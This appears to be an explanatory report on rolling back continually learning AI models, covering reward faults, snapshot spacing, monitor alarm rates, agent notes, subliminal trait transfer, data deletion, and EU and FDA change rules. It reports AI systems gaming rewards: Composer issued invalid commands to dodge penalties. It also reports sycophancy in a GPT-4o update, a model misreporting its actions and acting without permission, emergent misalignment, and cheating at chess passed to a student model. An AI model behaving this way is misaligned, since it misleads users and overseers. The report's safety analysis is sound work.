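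The whole cycle takes about five hours. A short cycle helps training because feedback on an older version is a less reliable guide to changing the current one.

The main test, CursorBench, consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), other tests check whether the model follows instructions and whether it leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question. The tests listed there cover coding and cooperation with the user, but not refusals of dangerous requests.

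Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users at the same time. For Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

Composer twice learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor used to discard training examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts those commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw in monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

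### Correcting the reward or restoring the weights

In both cases Jackson and colleagues describe changing the reward and do not mention restoring an old checkpoint. Changing the reward was reasonable. The faults came from the reward, so an older version trained further on the same reward would probably have learned the same tricks again. Neither fault was dangerous, and users could put up with a somewhat worse assistant while later updates corrected it.

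If a model's refusals of malware requests weaken, the operator would need to roll back the model and also correct the reward or remove the bad data before learning resumes. Rollback protects users as soon as it is complete, but it leaves the cause in place.

Further training can sometimes undo a serious fault quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that became broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on correct health information for 35 steps reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. But the paper suggests that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the wider misalignment, while training on the original subject does more to reverse what the insecure code changed in the model. The repaired model might therefore still write insecure code. Restoring the weights from before the bad training would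 remove both the misalignment and the insecure coding, along with anything useful learned since.

Correcting a reward can also come too late to fix a model's successor. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often because a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured mentioning them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other replies. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the habit immediately. After finding a fault, an operator therefore has to check every version already in training as well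 as the one in use.

### How OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

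The update combined several changes, including fresher data, new ways of using feedback and memory, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI used its tests of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress, so a poor result on those would not normally have stopped a release. OpenAI decided not to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

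The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had been trained to improve those ratings, and people sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. Cursor's A/B test may have a similar weakness, since fewer dissatisfied messages could mean that the code is better or that the model has learned to avoid complaints.

| April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
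|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27, late at night | Changed the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | Finished restoring it for free users, with paying users to follow that day |

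The dates for free and paying users come from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Changing the prompt was faster, so OpenAI used that as a temporary measure.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over deception, hallucination, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

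A second rollback followed in June 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI had intended the update only to improve the length of replies.

### Reversals in 2026

A fault in honesty stopped a release in 2026. OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The model was less lazy, but it was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to the *Wall Street Journal* as quoted by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. OpenAI had nothing to roll back because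 it never released this version to the public.

The closest public parallel to the GPT-4o rollback in 2026 involved settings and software, with no change to any weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. It reversed this after 34 days because users preferred better answers.
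- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made it forgetful. It fixed this after 15 days.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. It removed the instruction after four days.

Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one of these, the instruction to be brief lowered scores by 3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so replacing the newer model with the older one would not have solved that problem. An operator should therefore save the prompt, settings and software version with each snapshot, and compare these before attributing a problem to the weights.

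### How far apart snapshots should be

A rollback can only return to a version that someone saved. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, show how much can change between two snapshots. They trained LoRA adapters for 12 open models on about 5,400 examples of insecure code, and a second set on secure code for comparison. They tested both sets at intervals during the roughly 40 training steps, using 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model rated how aligned each completion was.

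Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds tested, and three more did so with one. In these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly worse than the one trained on secure code. They also measured how much of the task, writing insecure code, the model had learned by then. The last column of the table shows which snapshot an operator could have used if it had saved one every 20 steps, assuming that all earlier checkpoints were safe too.

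| Model and seed | Last safe step | Task learned by then | Last safe snapshot at 20-step spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 100 | 8 | 93.3% | Start |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 200 | 8 | 100% | Start |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 200 | 36 | 98.5% | Step 20 |
| Qwen3-235B, 100 | 24 | 96.6% | Step 20 |
| Qwen3-235B, 200 | 12 | 75.1% | Start |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, 200 | 32 | 100% | Step 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 200 | 28 | 87.2% | Step 20 |

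In five of the seven cases, an earlier checkpoint avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. With snapshots 20 steps apart, three of the seven models would have had to go back to the start and lose everything they had learned. The safe period ended at step 24 in one Qwen3-235B run and at step 12 in the other, so an operator cannot reuse a safe stopping point from one run in another.

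In this experiment, a checkpoint counted as "safe" if a test found no significant difference, but the test could miss a small one. Some early checkpoints were worse than they looked. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B, for example, behaved much like the fully trained one under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. General misalignment and loss of truthfulness can also appear separately. Of 15 cases with at least one of these faults, only five had both.

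Saving checkpoints more often does not help when the fault is part of what the model is learning. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the training progress. No checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the task performance. If CodeBot learned to write malware from users who asked for it, an earlier checkpoint would be safer mainly because it had learned less about writing malware.

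For a model in continuous use, the cost of a rollback depends on both the spacing of snapshots and the delay in noticing a fault. If snapshots are s hours apart and a fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two of them, the latest clean snapshot is on average s/2 hours older than the fault:

learning lost ≈ time since the fault began + s/2

If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, rolling back loses about 74.5 hours of learning on average when the operator saves every five hours, and 156 hours when it saves once a week. The time between saves matters less when a fault goes unnoticed for longer, but the operator then has to keep snapshots for longer. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse its reasoning setting. If recognizing a fault took that long, an operator releasing every five hours would need to keep about 163 versions. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 2.6 TB of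 served weights or 18 TB of full snapshots.

Some customers have no intermediate snapshots to roll back to. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final version of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained the model at 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### What to do about an alarm

A monitor that raised an alarm for every fault and never for a safe model could trigger rollbacks automatically. The seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues, which reads drift from a model's activations, missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. A model updated every five hours has 4.8 new versions a day, so even if it always stayed safe, the expected number of false alarms would be

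4.8 × 0.02 = 0.096 a day, or one about every ten days

An operator could wait for two alarms in a row before rolling back, which would reduce false alarms to about one every 17 months if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because two versions made five hours apart are nearly identical, so whatever caused the first false alarm would probably also cause the second. Waiting would also leave a dangerous version in use for another five hours.

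The problem is larger with private adapters because harmful ones may be rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 adapters are harmful:

harmful adapters flagged: 100 × 0.982 ≈ 98

safe adapters flagged: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

Only about one alarm in 21 would be correct. In the original experiment, 213 of 218 alarms were correct, because nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous. Both calculations use the same error rates for the monitor and differ only in the share of dangerous models.

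These rates come from laboratory fine-tuning with LoRA on one dataset at a time, so live use could produce more errors of both kinds. Cursor's training changes all the weights, and the monitor was much less reliable with that kind of training. The size of the drift also stopped growing within the first ten steps, so it no longer showed how far the misalignment had developed.

The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm acting on it would do. If one alarm in 21 is correct, an operator that permanently deletes every flagged adapter would lose about 20 safe ones for every harmful one. That makes sense only if leaving a harmful adapter in use is more than about 20 times as bad as deleting a safe one. Switching an adapter off for a few hours does much less harm. The operator could give the 2,096 affected users the base model while it runs a full behavioural test on their adapters.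 At 500 prompts per adapter, the test would take about 1 million replies, compared with 50 million to test every adapter.

When a shared model changes every five hours, the least disruptive precaution is to delay a flagged version and keep the previous one in service. Users lose only a few hours of improvement, and the operator has time to test. If the flagged version is already in use, restoring the previous one loses similarly little, provided that the fault first appeared in the flagged version.

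### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users first, then to everyone else if no problem appears. This limits how many people a fault can affect. It also keeps the old version running, so the operator can roll back by redirecting requests to it, without loading old weights onto every server. In response to its three faults, Anthropic promised gradual releases, broader tests and waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable.

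A rollout stage has to last long enough for a fault to appear. Suppose a product handles a million conversations a day, 1% of them go to the new version, and a dangerous reply occurs once in 10,000 conversations. After five hours, or about 2,080 conversations, the chance that at least one such reply has occurred is 19%. It reaches 63% after a day and 95% after three days. Someone also has to recognize the reply as dangerous. In those three days, Cursor's cycle could have produced 14 more versions.

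If Cursor put only some versions through a three-day stage, most users would be giving feedback on an older version than the one in training, which the short cycle is meant to avoid. Sending more users to the new version at first would reveal faults sooner but expose more people to them. For rare and serious faults, tests that provoke them are a better use of five hours than waiting for them to occur.

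How well staging works also depends on what the operator measures at each stage. The GPT-4o update passed a small trial with real users because the trial did not measure sycophancy.

### The last good version or the base model

The last good version usually preserves the most useful learning, but it may already have the fault, because the tests it passed missed it. The operator should first write a test for the fault and run it on older snapshots. If the fault stayed in every version after it first appeared, the operator can test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the first faulty version, and repeat. Searching a year's 1,752 versions this way takes about 11 tests. Gradual drift has no single starting point, so the operator must decide how much drift is acceptable and choose the latest version that is clearly below that limit.

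The base model has usually had the most thorough evaluation, and it contains nothing learned from users. It is the better choice when the operator doesn't know when the fault began, suspects that someone has been feeding the model harmful data for months, or has no snapshot that passes the new test. If a private adapter is rolled back to the base model, the user loses only some personalization.

Returning a heavily adapted model to its base can greatly reduce its performance. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists CursorBench scores of 61.3% for Composer 2, 44.2% for its predecessor Composer 1.5, and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Rolling back even to the previous major version would leave users with a much weaker model, so an operator in this position has a strong reason to keep recent snapshots and to evaluate some of them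 as thoroughly as a new release.

An old version can also become harder to restore. According to its release notes, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, and moved conversations that had used GPT-5.1 to newer models. To roll back quickly to a retired model, an operator needs its weights, servers that can run it, the prompt written for it, and recent results from the current tests.

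## What remains after an earlier state is restored?

Restoring a snapshot puts back the old weights, and a hash can confirm that they match exactly. But restoring the weights doesn't change anything the model produced in the meantime. By the time CodeBot's operator rolls back, the assistant may have written notes for its own later sessions, code that customers now run, and thousands of replies that the operator planned to use as training data. Any of these can bring back the behaviour that prompted the rollback.

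### Notes that outlast the weights

Many assistants save notes during a session and load them into the context at the start of the next one. Suppose CodeBot has learned that users accept short code more readily. In month five it writes in a project's notes file that the team prefers short code and that it should leave out input checks, the lines that stop a program from processing malformed data. In month six the operator notices the insecure code and restores the weights from month one. If f is the computation that produces a reply, the rollback changes only one of its three inputs:

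before: reply = f(W₅, notes, request)

after: reply = f(W₁, notes, request)

The next day a developer asks for a function that stores a customer's address. The program loads the notes, and the restored model follows the team's apparent preference and leaves out the checks. The developer accepts the code, so the model adds a note that the short version worked. The operator's tests still pass because they run with an empty notes file.

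Notes can have this effect even if the weights never change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and summarized the strategies it had used. With those summaries in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found smaller effects in all seven models they tested, using notes that came only from harmless tasks. For five of the models, they also replaced the notes with neutral instructions of the same length, which approximates clearing the notes. The table gives the share of harmful requests that a web-browsing agent carried out.

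| Model | Without notes | With notes | With neutral text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the notes covering how to complete tasks but not when to decline them. An operator searching these notes for harmful content would have found none. Adding notes about refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

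In both studies, the models that wrote and read the notes had the same weights. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that an unaltered model sometimes acts on notes left by a misaligned one, even when the operator has replaced the misaligned model with a more capable one.

Operators can save the notes with each snapshot and restore both together, but this also discards useful notes written since. If every note is labelled with the version of the model that wrote it, the operator can remove only those written after the fault began. Summaries complicate this because a drifted version may have condensed older, sound notes into a new one. Few systems offer such tools. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that research concentrates on storing and retrieving information,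 and that rollback is the rarest capability.

### Actions, caches and rewards

The effects of an agent's actions also remain after a rollback. *MMLA* (2026), a design for models that adapt in use, notes that restoring a digital state cannot undo a transaction or a disclosure. In this design, new versions can therefore only propose such actions, and a separately controlled program decides whether to carry them out.

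A rollback can cause an action to happen twice. Suppose an operator saves an agent's state at 10:00, the agent orders a server at 10:05, and the operator restores the saved state at 10:10. The order still stands, but the agent has no record of it and may order again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes this problem and finds no general mechanism that keeps an agent's snapshots consistent with the outside services it uses. In simple cases, the operator can store a record of the agent's actions separately from the snapshot, or give each order a unique number so that the supplier ignores a repeat.

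Even an update that lasts for only one reply can do lasting harm, because discarding it doesn't undo what the model said while it was active. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that brief training on users' prompts raised compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 17%.

The server should also discard attention caches and saved fast-weight memories from the drifted version. Search indexes can hold copies of text that the operator has removed elsewhere. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing the model alone cannot show that information has gone from the whole system.

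Reward models, the separate networks that score replies during reinforcement learning, are easier to overlook. Developers often train them on pairs of replies that people have compared. If all the replies came from the drifted CodeBot and none contained input checks, the reward model could not have learned from them that checks matter. It might also have learned to prefer short code. Once learning resumes, its scores would train the restored model toward the same fault. The operator therefore has to roll back the reward model too, or retrain it on replies from before the fault.

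### Text that enters later training

OpenAI's investigation of its models' frequent mentions of goblins shows how a fault can spread through text. The reward for the "Nerdy" personality had favoured mentions of goblins and gremlins. As these mentions rose under that personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without it. OpenAI then found many examples of the words in the conversations used to train GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The models had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so a filter for goblins alone would have missed part of the problem.

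Published text can return in the same way. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the training data included about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a model acted out a fictional scenario. The transcripts lacked the instructions that explained the fiction, and an early snapshot sometimes treated invented details as facts about itself. Anthropic largely removed the behaviour by training the model on responses based on those of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the transcripts had not influenced. Old versions are therefore also worth keeping as a source of examples of how a model should behave. Anthropic now adds markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from training.

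### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In both of these cases, someone could have found the problem by searching the data for the right words. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first described this in 2025, with experiments of the following kind:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything but numbers.
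3. Researchers train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the numbers without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

The strength of the effect depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all the weights, and 87% of the time with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded that the effect depends on LoRA and is weak at both very low and very high ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, however, they found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. Training all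 the weights could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data.

Skills can pass to a student as well. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in a text and then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. That student learned from the teacher's number sequences and its probabilities for each next token, which gave it more information than text alone.

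### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. To see why, suppose a model has two weights, both 0. It continues number sequences according to their sum, and its preference for owls equals the first weight. In the teacher, the first weight has risen to 0.1, so the sum is also 0.1. A student that starts with both weights at 0 and learns only to match the sum will raise each to 0.05, acquiring half of the teacher's preference for owls without seeing any data about owls. In a different base model, number sequences might depend on a second and a third weight, while the preference still depended on the first. Training would then raise those two weights and leave the preference at 0.

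The same reasoning applies to larger models if the teacher has moved only a small distance from the shared base. Let Δ be the teacher's shift in weights, and let J record how strongly each output responds to each weight. With a squared-error loss, the student's first training step is approximately

step = α JᵀJ Δ

where α is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is α‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the text is about.

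Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a similar pattern in activations. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in one direction, and the student learns a shift in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift along the teacher's direction removed more than half of the trait. Different models represent the same preference in different directions, so a shift that helps one model predict its own numbers may not help another.

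A shared base is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared pairs of small models that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or their whole design. They trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model, then counted how many other students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in those students' probability of naming the animal.

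| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row except the last is for Pythia models with 160 million weights. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities and not just from its text, pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage.

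### Training a restored model on its successor's replies

An operator might want to recover the useful learning lost in a rollback by training the restored CodeBot on replies that users accepted during the months that were rolled back. The drifted CodeBot would then be the restored model's teacher, and an unusually close one, because its weights are the restored weights plus the later updates. Removing every reply with insecure code might not be enough, because the remaining replies could still carry some of the drift. Replaying the log has the same weakness if the log contains replies from the drifted version.

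Two features of a live product could make this worse. Private adapters usually have a low rank, and Feng and colleagues found the strongest transfer at low rank. A product also normally uses the same system prompt throughout, and the effect depends on that prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of replies with the system prompt used in training, 19.9% with a different one and 12.9% with none.

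The risk for a real product remains uncertain, however. In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave each teacher a single strong trait, and the students often learned only from one teacher's output. Months of varied conversations with a slightly drifted model might transfer much less. As a precaution, the operator can label every stored reply with the model version that produced it and exclude replies from the faulty period from later training. Users' messages from that period are safer to train on, and the restored model can generate new replies to them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also describes a way to identify a hidden trait from the student's LoRA update, without access to the training data.

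### Old snapshots and deleted data

Keeping snapshots conflicts with deleting data. Suppose Ana asks an operator in June to delete her conversations, which have helped train a shared model. The operator removes them from the log and replays it to rebuild the current version, but the snapshot from May still reflects them. If the operator rolls back to that snapshot in July, the conversations will influence the model again. The operator therefore needs a list of deletions that no rollback can alter, and has to apply it to every restored version before putting that version into service. Restoring an old notes file can similarly bring back deleted notes.

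An old snapshot can cause harm even if nobody puts it back into service. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025, first titled *Breaking the Gold Standard*), Wu, Pang and colleagues studied models retrained without the deleted text, which is usually considered the most reliable form of deletion. The new version alone revealed almost none of the deleted text. But someone with both the old and new versions could recover more of it than someone with only the old one, in some cases about twice as much, because the differences between the two point to what the operator removed. The increase was generally smaller for the larger of the two models tested. The experiments assumed that this person already knew the beginning of each passage, which in practice might be a patient's name and date of birth.

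The safest response is to delete every snapshot made before the deletion, but then the operator can no longer roll back to them. A retention limit is a compromise. If the operator deletes each snapshot after 30 days, and no law requires it to keep them longer, Ana's data will be gone from the stored versions within 30 days of her request. At Cursor's rate of release, the operator would still have 144 versions to choose from. But if a fault went unnoticed for more than 30 days, no clean snapshot would remain, and the operator would have to return to the base model.

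Deleting a snapshot also means deleting anything from which someone could rebuild it. RadixArk's system stores bitwise differences between versions, so anyone who has the later version and the difference can recover the earlier version. If the operator stores later versions only as a chain of differences, it must save a full copy of a later version before deleting the old snapshot.

Encryption makes deletion easier for private adapters. If the operator encrypts each user's snapshots with a separate key, destroying a user's key makes every snapshot of that user's adapter unreadable, including those on backup disks. This doesn't work for a shared model, because its weights combine what it learned from all users, and destroying the key would make the snapshot unusable for everyone.

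The operator of a shared model can restrict access. Few employees need both the current weights and an old snapshot, so the operator can store snapshots separately, require a second person's approval to open one, and record each use. It should also stop offering the old version to customers and ideally avoid showing them the model's exact token probabilities. Wu and colleagues warn that someone could save these probabilities before a deletion and compare them with the new ones afterwards. None of this helps if the developer has published the weights, because people who downloaded the old version can keep it.

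## What do laws and regulators require of a model that keeps changing?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act includes rules for AI systems that keep learning after release, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar scheme for medical devices. Under both, a company can describe future changes in advance so that it doesn't need a new approval for every update. Neither would normally apply to an ordinary coding assistant such as CodeBot.

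### Changes planned in advance under the AI Act

The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, and systems for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Before releasing one, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on accuracy, data, human oversight and other matters. According to *Article 43* on the European Commission's website, providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the listed purposes, including hiring.

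A substantial modification requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered.

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes.

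A provider can fix the training procedure and set limits on the results in advance, even though it cannot specify the future weights. Suppose a company sells an assistant that ranks job applications and retrains it every week on recruiters' feedback. The documentation could specify the training data, the tests each version must pass, and a rule that accuracy for any age group may not fall more than 2 percentage points below the assessed version's. CERRE likewise concludes that learning must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

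Enforcing such a limit takes a large enough test. Suppose that for 6% of applications, one version is right and the other wrong. The standard deviation of the paired differences is then about 0.245, and detecting a 2-point fall 80% of the time requires about

(2.8 × 0.245 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,180

applications in each age group. With 500, the test would miss the fall more than half the time.

The company also has to compare each new version with the assessed one. If it compared each Monday's version only with the previous Monday's, accuracy could fall by half a point a week without breaking the limit and be 26 points lower after a year. The company therefore has a practical reason to keep the assessed snapshot, whether or not the law requires it.

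It is hard to say whether several common changes are substantial. CERRE describes a hiring tool that its owner retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which may change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. In another hiring tool, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model. Whether either change is substantial depends largely on how broadly the provider wrote the first assessment. CERRE also lists unlearning among the changes that can alter a system's risks, so retraining a model to remove one person's data could require a new assessment unless the provider had planned for deletions.

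A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another. In a hospital example from CERRE, the maker of a system that estimates surgical risk recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. Two systems from other companies use its scores, one to recommend anaesthetic doses and the other to monitor patients for deterioration after surgery. Both may now receive scores outside the range their makers tested. Patients could be at greater risk even if none of the three systems has undergone a substantial modification.

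In June 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification.

### Feedback loops, logs and monitoring

The Act also addresses feedback loops in learning systems. Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the hiring assistant ranks older applicants slightly too low. Recruiters then interview and hire fewer of them, and at the next update the assistant learns from those decisions that older applicants are less suitable. Each update strengthens the bias, although no recruiter has done anything unusual. The company could weaken the loop by asking recruiters to judge a random sample of applications without seeing the ranking, and training the assistant on those judgments.

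Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a possible substantial modification (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). These logs need not be detailed enough for replay. Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*).

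### When the rules apply

Providers don't have to meet most of these requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed purposes and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It neither changed nor formally postponed the exception for learning systems, but that exception has little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

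Most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date remain exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation does not settle whether learning counts as a design change. A company that releases its hiring assistant in November 2027 could argue that weekly retraining was always part of the design, and that the assistant therefore stays exempt however much its weights change. If regulators accepted that argument, a system that had been learning for years would face less scrutiny than a frozen one released a month later.

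### General-purpose models and California's law

Under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, a company that modifies another company's model can take on some of the original provider's duties. Afdideh and colleagues report that the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company trains the same model further in the same way, the computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore reach the threshold after about 5 trillion more. At 100 million tokens a week, that would take about 960 years.

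Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's objection that a threshold based on computing can miss techniques that need little computing but change behaviour substantially, such as editing individual facts or steering activations. The experiment in which GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code supports this objection, since training on so few examples takes very little computing.

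California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, leaves more to the developer. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model of this kind. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they decide whether a change qualifies. A developer that updated such a model every week could set its criterion so high that no single update met it. Comparing each version with the last one that had a report, instead of with last week's, would prevent small changes from adding up unnoticed.

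### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a medical device generally needs a new FDA review if a software change could significantly alter its safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A predetermined change control plan lets the device's maker release certain later changes without another review. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) reports that the FDA drafted its guidance on these plans for AI devices in April 2023 and finalized it in December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

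A plan has three parts. Suppose the device is a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans:

- The description of modifications lists what will change. For example, the maker may retrain the program on images from new types of scanner.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It could require the program to find at least 92% of strokes in a set of scans that the training never uses.
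- The impact assessment examines the effects of the changes. Training on new scanners might make the program worse on old ones, so the maker would test both.

The FDA reviews the plan for changes together with the device. This gives the regulator more control than the EU has over a hiring tool, whose provider assesses its own planned changes.

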